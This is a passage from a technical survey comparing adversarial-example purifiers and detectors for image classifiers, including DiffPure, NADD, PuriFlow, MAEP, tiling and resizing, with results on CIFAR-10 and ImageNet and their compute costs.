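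The Defense-GAN experiments show this at a fixed image size. Fashion-MNIST's greyscale pictures of clothing are 28 pixels a side, like MNIST's images, but more varied. Samangouei and colleagues trained one classifier on original images and another on the GAN's reconstructions, then tested both on reconstructions of clean images. If the reconstructions matched the originals, the two classifiers would score the same. With 200 steps, the classifier trained on originals scored 1.5 percentage points lower on MNIST and 7.7 points lower on Fashion-MNIST.

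The largest images used to test Defense-GAN were CelebA faces at 64 pixels, with only two classes. The undefended classifiers were about 95% to 97% accurate on clean faces, and Defense-GAN kept accuracy at 75% to 82% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

ImageNet is far more varied. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a convolutional autoencoder to clean ImageNet images for Inception v3. On clean images, its output differed from the original by 0.036 on average. Attacks with a budget of 4/255 changed the images by 0.018 on the same scale, so the autoencoder altered clean images twice as much as the attacks did. Inception v3's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

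### Early attempts at larger images

Liao and colleagues blamed the autoencoder's bottleneck, the narrow middle layers that all the information must pass through. They replaced the autoencoder with a U-net, which has direct connections from the encoder's layers to the matching decoder layers. They also trained the network to predict the perturbation and subtract it, instead of reconstructing the whole image. These changes reduced the average error on clean images to 0.015 and restored clean accuracy to 75.3%.

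However, the U-net barely stopped the attack. Against perturbations of 4/255 made for the undefended classifier, accuracy was 14.5% with no defence, 51.4% with the autoencoder and 20.0% with the U-net, even though the U-net's images were much closer to the originals. Liao and colleagues traced the perturbation that remained after purification through the layers of Inception v3. It was small in the pixels but grew from layer to layer, and by the top layer it disturbed the classifier's features almost as much as the original attack had. They called this the error amplification effect.

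The high-level representation guided denoiser keeps the U-net but changes the training loss. It minimises ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖, where x̂ is the purified image, x is the clean image and f gives the classifier's output at a chosen high layer, whereas an ordinary denoiser minimises the pixel difference ‖x̂ − x‖. The version that used the scores just before the final probabilities reached 76.2% accuracy on clean images, 75.2% under attack at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255.

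The guided denoiser's output had more pixel noise than the adversarial image. The denoiser removed part of the perturbation and added a helpful one of its own, so it isn't really reconstructing the original. It still worked for a ResNet that wasn't used in its training, and for 250 classes absent from its training images. A similar denoiser won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 competition on defences.

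These results have two limits. Liao and colleagues trained the denoiser on 210,000 adversarial images made with the same types of attack as the test images, so unlike MagNet, it isn't independent of the attack. They also acknowledge that their "white-box" attacker knew about the classifier but not the denoiser. An attacker who knew about both could compute gradients straight through the U-net.

Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, avoided generative networks because they thought these were expressive enough only for small datasets. They instead rebuilt each image from 64 filters, each 8 by 8 pixels. Each filter has a map showing where and how strongly it appears in the image, and a penalty keeps most of the map values at zero. Because the filters are small, the method works on images of any size.

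Using a small set of filters keeps most of a perturbation out of the reconstruction, but it also limits the kinds of photograph the filters can reproduce. Sun and colleagues therefore sorted the training images into groups, four for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and learned a separate set of filters for each. An autoencoder chose the group for each input from a 32-pixel copy. Sun and colleagues also retrained the classifier on reconstructed images.

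Sun and colleagues tested the method on images from 32 to 224 pixels a side and reported that it beat earlier purifiers against most attacks, with clean accuracy close to that of an undefended classifier. Their perturbations were 4% or 8% of the image's L2 norm, far more than the 0.2% DeepFool needed on ImageNet. But the attacks didn't take the purifier into account, and they partly credited its success to the difficulty of computing gradients through it. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a later sparse-coding defence on CIFAR-10.

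### DiffPure: adding noise and running a diffusion model backwards

DiffPure, the method by Nie and colleagues, doesn't compress the image into a short code. It first hides the perturbation under random noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. A diffusion model has a time scale from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise. DiffPure takes the adversarial image x′ only part of the way, to a chosen time t*:

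x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · η,

where η is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The schedule β(t) sets how quickly noise enters, and α = exp(−∫β(t)dt), integrated from 0 to t*. As t* increases, α falls, which leaves less of the image and more noise.

DiffPure then runs the reverse equation from t* back to 0:

dx = −½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)]dt + √β(t) dw.

Here s is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction of change that would make a noisy image more plausible, and dw is a small amount of fresh noise. A computer solves the equation in steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps. The purified image then goes to the classifier.

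The noise is much larger than the perturbation. With a common schedule in which β rises from 0.1 to 20, t* = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps relative to the remaining image, which is enough to mask a perturbation of eight steps. At t* = 0.15, the standard deviation is about 66 steps. The subject usually remains recognisable because its shapes extend over many pixels, while the noise varies independently between pixels.

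Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise increases. The same proof applies to any two sets of images, so noise also makes pictures of cats harder to distinguish from pictures of dogs. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases the content, and the diffusion model then fills in something plausible but wrong.

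They also bound the L2 distance between the purified image and the clean one:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁√(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂γ,

where δ is the perturbation, γ is half the integral of β from 0 to t*, and C₂ depends on the largest value that s can take. C₁ grows roughly with √n, so this term allows about the same change per value at any image size. Every term that depends on t* increases with it. The bound therefore explains why t* should be small, but it doesn't show that DiffPure removes the perturbation.

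Nie and colleagues chose t* by experiment. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% under BPDA+EOT, an attack that approximates the purifier's gradient and averages over its randomness. They used 0.15 for ImageNet and up to 0.5 for a classifier that detects eyeglasses on faces, so a value that suits one task may not suit another.

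When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the reverse equation, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy was slightly higher. They think the randomness protected the model. Some of the difference may instead arise because random outputs make it harder for the attack to estimate useful gradients.

### DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

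For each type of classifier, the table compares DiffPure with the most robust adversarially trained model that Nie and colleagues list, excluding models trained on extra data. WideResNet and ResNet are convolutional networks, and DeiT-S is a transformer. All robust accuracies were measured under AutoAttack.

| Test set and budget | Classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
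|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 87.5% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.0% | 78.6% | 91.8% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 64.0% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.6% | 43.2% | 66.5% | 35.5% |

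Nie and colleagues measured DiffPure's clean accuracy on the full test sets, but its robust accuracy on only 512 random images from each, because attacking the purifier takes a lot of computation. With that sample size, a robust accuracy near 41% has a margin of error of about four points either way. They tested most of the competing models on the same images, which makes those comparisons more reliable than the margin suggests. The exception in the table is the adversarially trained DeiT-S, whose figure comes from another paper.

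The ImageNet sample also seems to have been slightly easy, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 37.9% on it but 35.0% on RobustBench, a public benchmark. DiffPure's 40.9% might therefore be a few points lower on a larger sample.

The figures also depend heavily on the attack. The next table uses the same defended classifiers throughout, WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 at 4/255 for ImageNet.

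| Attack on DiffPure | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 67.8% |
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 89.6% | 67.0% |
| Square Attack, which needs no gradients | 85.4% | 62.9% |
| BPDA+EOT | 81.4% | not reported |
| AutoAttack on the purifier and classifier together | 70.6% | 40.9% |

An attacker who is unaware of DiffPure causes almost no errors beyond those the system would make on clean images. An attacker who targets the whole system lowers accuracy on ImageNet by another 26 points. Robust accuracy measured under any one attack is only an upper limit, and stronger attacks have since lowered such figures for diffusion purifiers. Purification time also rises in proportion to t*, and Nie and colleagues consider the method too slow for real-time use.

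### How much clean accuracy reconstruction costs

We can roughly compare how much MagNet on CIFAR-10 and Liao and colleagues' denoisers on ImageNet reduce accuracy on unattacked images. The last column shows the points lost as a fraction of the original accuracy.

| Purifier | Test set | Undefended | Defended | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, reformer only | CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 89.0% | 1.6 | 1.8% |
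| MagNet with detectors | CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 86.8% | 3.8 | 4.2% |
| Autoencoder | ImageNet | 76.7% | 58.3% | 18.4 | 24.0% |
| U-net | ImageNet | 76.7% | 75.3% | 1.4 | 1.8% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | 76.7% | 76.2% | 0.5 | 0.7% |

Per 1,000 clean images, the classifier gets 16 fewer right on CIFAR-10 with MagNet's reformer and 184 fewer right on ImageNet with the autoencoder. Image size alone can't explain this gap, because the two test sets differ in other ways and MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder never shrinks the image between its layers, which gives it less of a bottleneck. The U-net result shows that a purifier can preserve clean accuracy on ImageNet, but the plain U-net does so partly by letting most of the attack through.

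A purifier that loses a points of accuracy on clean images and gains b points on attacked ones raises overall accuracy only when the share of adversarial images exceeds a/(a + b). The ImageNet autoencoder loses 18.4 points and gains 36.9 at 4/255, so it helps only if at least a third of all images are adversarial. The threshold is between 4% and 7% for MagNet with detectors on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, 20% for the plain U-net, and just under 1% for the guided denoiser. All of these thresholds assume an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. An attacker who does know about it can reduce b, which raises the threshold.

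## Making a purifier work on larger images: resizing, tiling and fewer steps

Most diffusion purifiers tested on ImageNet use a model trained on 256-pixel images. To protect a 1,024-pixel portrait, a developer has to shrink it, cut it into tiles or train a larger model. Computation is part of the problem, because a diffusion model processes the whole image at every denoising step. The computation in its convolutional layers grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and it can grow faster in attention layers, which compare each part of the image with every other part.

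### What a purifier costs to run

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) timed three purifiers on 256-pixel ImageNet images using one H100, a data-centre GPU. The last two columns convert these times into daily throughput, assuming the GPUs run 24 hours a day.

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Seconds per image | Images per GPU per day | GPUs for 100,000 images a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 | 80,000 | 2 |
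| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 | 20,900 | 5 |
| Lee and Kim's method, one run | 200 | 15.88 | 5,400 | 19 |
| Lee and Kim's method, eight runs | 620 | 46.98 | 1,800 | 55 |

Nguyen and colleagues claim a 47-fold speed-up for NADD over the eight-run method, but the times they report give 43.5. The speed-up over DiffPure is 3.8-fold, and would be closer to sixfold if DiffPure ran the 150 steps of its published ImageNet setting instead of 100. Each step takes about 40 milliseconds in both NADD and DiffPure, so NADD is faster almost entirely because it takes fewer steps.

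These times may differ on another system. An appendix to the same paper lists 2.5 seconds for 20 steps of NADD on ImageNet, which is more than three times the per-step time in the main table. Timing the purifier on the hardware planned for deployment would give a more reliable estimate.

A 1,024×1,024 image has 16 times as many pixels as a 256×256 one. If processing time grew only in proportion to the number of pixels, a model working at the larger size would need about 17 seconds per image with NADD and 66 with 100-step DiffPure. Purifying 100,000 images a day would then take 20 GPUs with NADD or 77 with DiffPure.

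### Shrinking the image first

The option that needs the least compute is to shrink the image to 256 pixels per side, purify it and enlarge the result to the size the classifier expects. Going from 1,024 to 256 pixels per side leaves one pixel for every 16, and enlarging can't recover the lost detail, which could matter for a task such as telling similar faces apart. Copying the fine detail back from the original would also restore the part of the perturbation in that detail.

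Shrinking an image weakens an ordinary perturbation. If the resizing averages each 4-by-4 block of pixels, independent random changes mostly cancel and their typical size falls by a factor of four. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect on protective perturbations, which photo owners add to stop image editors from altering their pictures. On 2-megapixel photos, a perturbation computed at full size changed the editor's output by 0.157 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. The effect fell to 0.077 when they halved the photo's side length and to 0.044 when they divided it by three.

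An attacker who expects the resizing can avoid this loss by making the same change to every pixel in a block, so that averaging leaves the change intact. Guo and colleagues prove that the attacker can do no better than this when the filter takes a weighted average with no negative weights, because no value in the shrunken image can then change by more than the L-infinity budget allowed in the original. If the attacker knows the filter, the defender therefore faces the same problem as if the image had been small to begin with.

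Choosing the size at random isn't a reliable fix either. Guo and colleagues' method, SRIM, optimises one perturbation over a range of sizes, concentrating on whichever size the perturbation currently affects least. They tested it with a budget of 4/255 on 160 photos with a median size of 11.3 megapixels. For one editor, the effect stayed between 0.463 and 0.515 as they divided the side length by factors from 2 to 8. The best earlier method fell to 0.192 at its weakest size. Attackers could try the same approach against a classifier, but these experiments cover only image editors.

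Compression removed much more of the perturbation's effect than resizing did. JPEG at quality 75 cut SRIM's worst-case effect from 0.398 to 0.150 on a subset of the photos, although the perturbation wasn't optimised to survive JPEG.

Attackers can also target the resizing step. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker hides a second picture that appears only when the system shrinks the first. This works because some resizing functions ignore most of the image. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side reads one pixel in 16, so an attacker can hide the second picture by overwriting just those pixels. A person looking at the full-size image may notice only some speckle, while the classifier receives only the hidden picture.

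Purification offers little protection against an image-scaling attack, because the picture that appears after resizing can be an ordinary photograph with no perturbation to remove. The attack also need not stay within a budget of 4/255, since it may change a few pixels by almost the full brightness range. The main remedy is to resize with a filter that averages all the pixels in each block.

To detect the attack, a system can shrink the image with its usual resizing function, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. If the image was attacked, the result is a different picture rather than the blurred copy an ordinary photo would produce. A similar check compares the outputs of two resizing filters. Both checks need a threshold, because sharp textures and fine text also change when resized.

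### Cutting the image into tiles

Tiling keeps the original resolution. GrIDPure, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describe in *Fragile by Design*, divides a 512-pixel image into overlapping 256-pixel squares, the size its diffusion model accepts. It purifies each square with a small amount of noise, averages the squares where they overlap and repeats the process. After each round it blends the new result with the previous one:

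xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − γ) · x̃ᵢ + γ · xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the image before the round, x̃ᵢ is the purified version and γ sets how much of the old image to keep. A higher γ preserves more detail but also more of the perturbation.

The number of tiles along each side is (side − 256) / (256 − overlap) + 1, rounded up. The times in the table are the tile counts multiplied by the H100 times given earlier, assuming each tile is purified once.

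| Image side (pixels) | Overlap (pixels) | Tiles | Time with 100-step DiffPure | Time with NADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | none | 4 | 17 s | 4.3 s |
| 512 | 128 | 9 | 37 s | 9.7 s |
| 1,024 | none | 16 | 66 s | 17 s |
| 1,024 | 64 | 25 | 103 s | 27 s |
| 1,024 | 128 | 49 | 202 s | 53 s |

At 1,024 pixels, an overlap of 128 pixels triples the number of tiles, and the computation grows with it. Purifying 100,000 images a day would then take 62 GPUs with NADD or 235 with DiffPure. GrIDPure's computation grows with the tile count in the same way, but it also depends on the number of rounds and the steps in each.

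Without overlap, seams can appear between tiles because the purifier adds different random noise to neighbouring tiles and may redraw an edge slightly differently on each side of the boundary. Averaging the overlap hides the seam, but it also blurs fine texture that differs between the two tiles.

A tile also lacks the context of the whole image. A 256-pixel tile covers a sixteenth of a 1,024-pixel portrait and might contain only a cheek or part of an ear. A diffusion model trained on whole photographs has had little training on images like that, and with enough noise it may fill the tile with something that doesn't belong on a face. GrIDPure's small steps reduce this risk by leaving most of the tile visible at each step. However, a perturbation that varies slowly across several tiles could look like ordinary shading within each one, and small steps would probably leave it in place.

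GrIDPure was designed for a different problem, removing the protective perturbations that owners add to their photos so that image generators can't learn to reproduce them. Chen and colleagues tested four such protections on portraits used to train DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator a particular person's face. None remained effective after purification, but two conventional smoothing filters also defeated them. Removing such fragile perturbations is weak evidence that tiling would protect a classifier, especially from an attacker who accounts for the tiles.

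### Taking fewer steps

A developer can reduce the number of steps by adding less noise at the start or by removing the same noise in longer steps. Adding less noise leaves more of the perturbation in the image. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, ran DiffPure for 10 steps on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. Clean accuracy was 74.5%, but robust accuracy was 38.9% under PGD at 4/255, even though the attack targeted only the classifier. At 150 steps, DiffPure had kept 67.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, which also targeted only the classifier.

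Longer steps can fail when the model or the solver isn't suited to them. In a test in the supplement to *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, using only every fifth step of a purifier that normally takes 90 lowered clean accuracy from 73.4% to 54.0% and robust accuracy from 66.5% to 49.6%. Robust accuracy was again measured under a PGD attack designed without taking the purifier into account.

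NADD uses EDM2, a newer type of diffusion model designed to need fewer steps. This reduces running time but required new training. Nguyen and colleagues trained their ImageNet model on 64 H100s for 917,000 iterations of 2,048 images each. Someone who already has a DiffPure model would therefore need a newly trained model to use NADD.

NADD also adds more noise than DiffPure. To stop the extra noise from erasing the subject, it pulls the working image back towards the input during the early denoising steps:

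new image = (1 − w) · D + w · (x′ + u),

where D is what the solver would normally produce next, x′ is the input and u is a random change with an L2 norm between 0.75 and 1.0. Nguyen and colleagues call the target region a ring, because it excludes images too close to the input as well as those too far away. An image too close to an adversarial input would still contain the perturbation.

The published settings make this pull very strong. On ImageNet, w stays above 0.95 until the noise level, which starts at 2.0, falls to 0.78. According to the formula, each of these steps replaces at least 95% of the working image with a slightly altered copy of the input, perturbation included. After that the pull stops, and the diffusion model has to remove the perturbation in the remaining steps. A CIFAR-10 experiment supports this reading, since robust accuracy fell almost to zero when Nguyen and colleagues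 kept the pull on until the end.

It is therefore unclear how much the extra starting noise helps remove the perturbation. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the starting noise up to a level of 16, but Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, some of the gain comes from making the attack worse at finding perturbations, and a better attack could undo part of it. They say that NADD doesn't depend on hiding gradients, and their attacks computed full gradients averaged over 20 random runs, but they leave attacks tailored to the pull for future work.

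Nguyen and colleagues used the same L2 range for the ring on 32-pixel and 256-pixel images. Measured over pixels, that range allows only an eighth as much change per value at 256 pixels as at 32. A ring scaled with the side length might behave quite differently, so the published range may not suit NADD when it is adapted to larger images.

On 256-pixel ImageNet images, NADD had 76.2% clean accuracy and 44.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with the attack aimed at the purifier and classifier together. Lee and Kim's eight-run method had 70.7% and 42.2%. The difference in speed is much more convincing than the two-point lead in robust accuracy, which is well within the sampling error because Nguyen and colleagues attacked only 512 images. They also took the competing figures from earlier papers.

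The reported robust accuracy may also be too high. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, NADD kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 59.5% under PGD with gradients averaged over the purifier's randomness. Nguyen and colleagues report no ImageNet result for this stronger attack.

One-step methods reduce the number of steps further. OSCP, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, uses consistency distillation, which trains a model to turn a noisy image into a clean one without the intermediate steps. ScoreOpt instead repeats a one-step denoiser a few times. In Park and colleagues' timings on CIFAR-10, five ScoreOpt iterations took 0.51 seconds, compared with 5.27 seconds for 100 ordinary steps.

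Removing noise in a single step is harder when there is more of it, because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. A one-step purifier therefore can't be judged on speed alone and needs the same tests of clean accuracy and robustness as a slower one.

### Adding super-resolution

Super-resolution models enlarge an image and fill in plausible fine detail. Park and colleagues use one in PuriFlow, which doubles the image's side length, shrinks it back to its original size and then runs DiffPure. Enlarging and shrinking the image serves only as a filter. The diffusion model still works at 256 pixels, so super-resolution doesn't help PuriFlow accept larger images.

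Super-resolution is meant to repair some of the damage before the diffusion model adds noise. Park and colleagues used VGG-19, a standard image classifier, to compare the features of purified images with those of the originals. Super-resolution restored the features in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, better than diffusion did. Diffusion alone couldn't recover them even with more steps. Combining the two methods brought the features closer to the originals at all the layers compared.

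With ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, PuriFlow reached 52.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.9% for DiffPure, and 71.7% clean accuracy, compared with 67.8%. The attack targeted the whole system, but Park and colleagues followed DiffPure's implementation of AutoAttack, which approximates the gradients through the diffusion process. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this approximation can overstate robustness, so PuriFlow's higher score doesn't show that it is more robust than NADD, which scored 44.2%.

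DiffAttack, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, lowered PuriFlow's robust accuracy to 43.8% and DiffPure's to 28.1%. The gain from super-resolution remained large, but absolute accuracy fell by nine points.

Wavelet denoising, a simpler and conventional way to remove fine noise, may give much of the same benefit as super-resolution. When Park and colleagues substituted it, robust accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 68.7% to 69.5% for the super-resolution models, whose clean accuracy was up to two points higher. All of these tests used 90 diffusion steps and an attack designed without taking the purifier into account, so they don't show whether wavelet denoising would work as well against an attacker who knew more about the defense.

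Super-resolution takes about 0.01 seconds per image, and Park and colleagues report a total of 1.09 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. That total is for 10 diffusion steps, while the 52.9% robust accuracy against AutoAttack used 130. No single setting achieved both that speed and that accuracy. The supplement gives about 16 seconds per image for 130 steps, so processing 100,000 images a day would take 19 GPUs. DiffPure took 19 seconds with 150 steps.

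Enlarging the image by a factor of eight instead of two took five times as much computation and lowered both clean and robust accuracy by about two points. Repeating the super-resolution step without diffusion also lowered clean accuracy, and its gains in robust accuracy levelled off within three rounds.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* describes a related method that blurs the image to weaken the perturbation and then restores the detail. Dai and colleagues report that it suits larger images better than 32-pixel ones. This is plausible, because a blur a few pixels wide can erase an object's defining features at 32 pixels but barely affects its overall shape at 256. Errors in the restored detail may still affect the classifier.

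### Reusing a purifier trained on small images

Training a purifier on small images and then using it on large ones would avoid much of the computation. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, tried this with MAEP, an autoencoder that purifies an image in one pass. During training, they hid half of each adversarial image in patches two pixels wide and trained the network to reproduce the whole clean image. It learned to remove perturbations by reconstructing the visible patches, and to preserve the picture's content by filling in the hidden ones. When MAEP is used to purify an image, no patches are hidden.

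A version of MAEP trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on ImageNet without further training reached 77.8% clean accuracy and 70.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 78.0% and 73.9% for a version trained on ImageNet. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 version had 66.2% robust accuracy. The small drop in accuracy suggests that what MAEP learned about fine texture applies to both datasets, despite the difference in image size.

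Chen and Lu's written summary of these results is misleading. It gives MAEP a clean accuracy of about 75% and compares this with 68.6% for DiffPure and 68.1% for ScoreOpt. The last two figures are averages of clean and robust accuracy, and MAEP's appears to be as well, since its average was 74.2%. MAEP still has the highest clean accuracy in the results table, at 77.8%, compared with 70.0% for DiffPure and 70.1% for ScoreOpt.

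A bigger problem is that Chen and Lu used AutoAttack on the classifier alone, so the attacker didn't account for the purifier. DiffPure scored 67.1% in this comparison, but only 40.9% when AutoAttack targeted the whole system. MAEP could fall further, because an attacker can compute gradients straight through it, as with MagNet's reformer. MAEP also learned from adversarial examples, as Liao and colleagues' denoiser did, so it may do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

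MAEP's high clean accuracy comes partly from changing the image very little. Chen and Lu's image-quality scores correspond to an RMS change of about 5 brightness steps for MAEP and 14 for DiffPure. Chen and Lu also tested DDA, a diffusion method for restoring images damaged by blur, noise and similar faults. With DDA, the classifier kept 77.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet but only 1.4% robust accuracy, even though the attack didn't take DDA into account.

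Diffusion purifiers seem to transfer less well between datasets, even when the images are the same size. Chen and Lu applied DiffPure to CIFAR-10 using a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but different classes. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 69.0%, compared with 89.5% for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

### Comparing the results on ImageNet

The table lists the main results for ResNet-50 at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. All come from ImageNet photographs at the usual 224 or 256 pixels, so they don't show how well a purifier protects a classifier at 512 or 1,024 pixels.

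| Purifier | Attack | Attack accounts for the purifier? | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 150 steps | AutoAttack | yes | 67.8% | 40.9% |
| NADD | AutoAttack | yes | 76.2% | 44.2% |
| PuriFlow, 130 steps | AutoAttack | yes | 71.7% | 52.9% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | yes | 67.8% | 28.1% |
| PuriFlow | DiffAttack | yes | 71.7% | 43.8% |
| PuriFlow, 10 steps | Square Attack | only by querying the system | 74.0% | 68.4% |
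| PuriFlow, 10 steps | PGD | no | 74.1% | 49.9% |
| MAEP, trained on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | no | 77.8% | 70.6% |
| MAEP, trained on ImageNet | AutoAttack | no | 78.0% | 73.9% |

The clean accuracies aren't directly comparable either, because the researchers used different versions of ResNet-50. Without a defence, Park and colleagues' version was 76.1% accurate and Chen and Lu's was 80.9%. PuriFlow with 130 steps lost 4.4 points and the CIFAR-10 version of MAEP lost 3.0, a smaller difference than the table suggests. Nguyen and colleagues don't list their classifier's accuracy without a defence. NADD didn't reduce clean accuracy if they used the same version as Park and colleagues, but if they used a stronger one, some of its lead over DiffPure came from the classifier.

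## Choosing a detector and setting its threshold

A detector harms a clean image only if it flags it by mistake, whereas a purifier alters every image. Most detectors give each image a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A developer has to decide which signal to base the score on and how many false alarms to accept to catch more attacks.

### What the detectors measure

Aldahdooh and colleagues divide detectors into supervised ones, which learn from adversarial examples, and unsupervised ones, which learn only from clean images. A supervised detector usually does better on the attacks in its training data and is less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

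Some detectors use the classifier's activations, the numbers its internal layers produce for an image. Metzen and colleagues trained a second network to separate clean images from attacked ones using the output of one layer of a trained classifier. They generated new adversarial examples during training instead of using a fixed set.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly an image gains neighbours as the distance from it grows. On a flat surface, doubling the distance takes in four times as many points, and in d dimensions it takes in 2^d times as many. If the k nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁ to rₖ, the usual estimate is

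LID = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹.

The detector computes this score from the classifier's activations, and a simple model learns which values suggest an attack. The training data also include clean images with added random noise, labelled as clean, so that the detector doesn't treat all noise as an attack.

Natural scene statistics (NSS) come from research on image quality. An NSS detector subtracts the average nearby brightness from each pixel and divides the result by the local contrast. The resulting values follow a fairly predictable distribution in ordinary photographs, and an adversarial perturbation distorts that distribution. The detector summarises the distribution in 18 numbers and passes them to a model trained on clean images and PGD attacks. It doesn't need the protected classifier's output, so it can run in parallel with the classifier.

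Feature squeezing removes detail from an image and checks how much the classifier's answer changes. The usual methods store each colour with fewer bits or smooth the image. The score is the largest difference between the original's class probabilities and those of any simplified copy. Feature squeezing needs no training beyond choosing the threshold, but the classifier has to run several times.

Neural-network invariant checking (NIC) learns from clean images how activations normally behave within each layer and change from one layer to the next. It fits a separate model to each of these patterns and combines their outputs with a final model. An image can look normal at one layer even when the network reaches its label in an unusual way.

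### What happened on ImageNet

For their 2021 review, Aldahdooh and colleagues collected the available ImageNet results, including the figures below, from earlier papers and didn't repeat the tests. BIM is a version of FGSM that takes several small steps.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 82% on average | 14.5% | the NIC paper |
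| NSS | 84% | 6.2% | the NSS paper |
| Feature squeezing | 43% for FGSM, 64% for BIM | not given | the NIC paper |
| NIC | 90% or more on average | 14.6% | the NIC paper |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because LID and feature squeezing were tested as competitors in the paper that introduced NIC, while the NSS figure comes from separate tests. The 84% for NSS probably applies to the Carlini-Wagner attack alone, since the review elsewhere reports an average of 90% or more for NSS on ImageNet. NIC also increased a ResNet-50's running time by up to 28%.

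The review gives no ImageNet figures for MagNet's detector, which flags images with a large reconstruction error. It reports only that the detector didn't scale well and had a high false-positive rate, citing Liao and colleagues' work on denoisers.

The next table gives the average detection rate, followed by the false-positive rate, from the review's own experiments. The attacker has white-box access to the classifier but doesn't know about the detector.

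| Detector | MNIST, 28 pixels | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | Tiny ImageNet, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 76.1% / 1.2% | 67.1% / 10.0% | 45.9% / 8.1% |
| NSS | 77.2% / 0% | 47.9% / 6.6% | 44.8% / 21.9% |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6% / 5.3% | 43.9% / 5.1% | 28.6% / 5.3% |
| MagNet's detector | 78.7% / 0.2% | 10.1% / 0.8% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| NIC | 99.8% / 10.1% | 78.7% / 10.1% | 100% / 10.1% |

On Tiny ImageNet, MagNet's detector flagged attacked images barely more often than clean ones. NIC caught every attack there, including the very small ones, although it had missed a fifth of the very small attacks on CIFAR-10. A perfect score is surprising because Tiny ImageNet is the harder dataset, so it is worth repeating the test before relying on the result. NIC might have picked up some difference in how the attacked images were prepared.

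Averages also don't show how much LID's detection rate varies by attack. On Tiny ImageNet, it detected 97.5% of PGD attacks at an L-infinity budget of 16/255 but none from five other attack settings, even though its developers' procedure trains it separately on each attack. When Aldahdooh and colleagues created PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 using a substitute classifier, LID's detection rate at 8/255 fell from 94% to 3%.

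The review offers several reasons for the poor results on larger datasets. ImageNet's photographs contain more noise, which blurs the boundary between clean and attacked images for LID. Distances between images become less informative in high dimensions. Statistical methods perform poorly when there are many classes, and noisy training images may have caused NSS's false alarms on Tiny ImageNet. These explanations are plausible, but the review didn't test any of them by changing one factor and holding the others fixed.

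Image size doesn't explain all of the evidence. NSS did much worse on 64-pixel Tiny ImageNet than on full ImageNet, though the attacks differed. On ImageNet, multiLID, a later version of LID, reached 99.5% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 and 89.3% against PGD, according to figures collected in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (Lorenz, Durall and Keuper, 2024). A detector can evidently use this signal even in noisy photographs, at least when it was trained on the attack.

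### Detectors that hold up or improve on larger images

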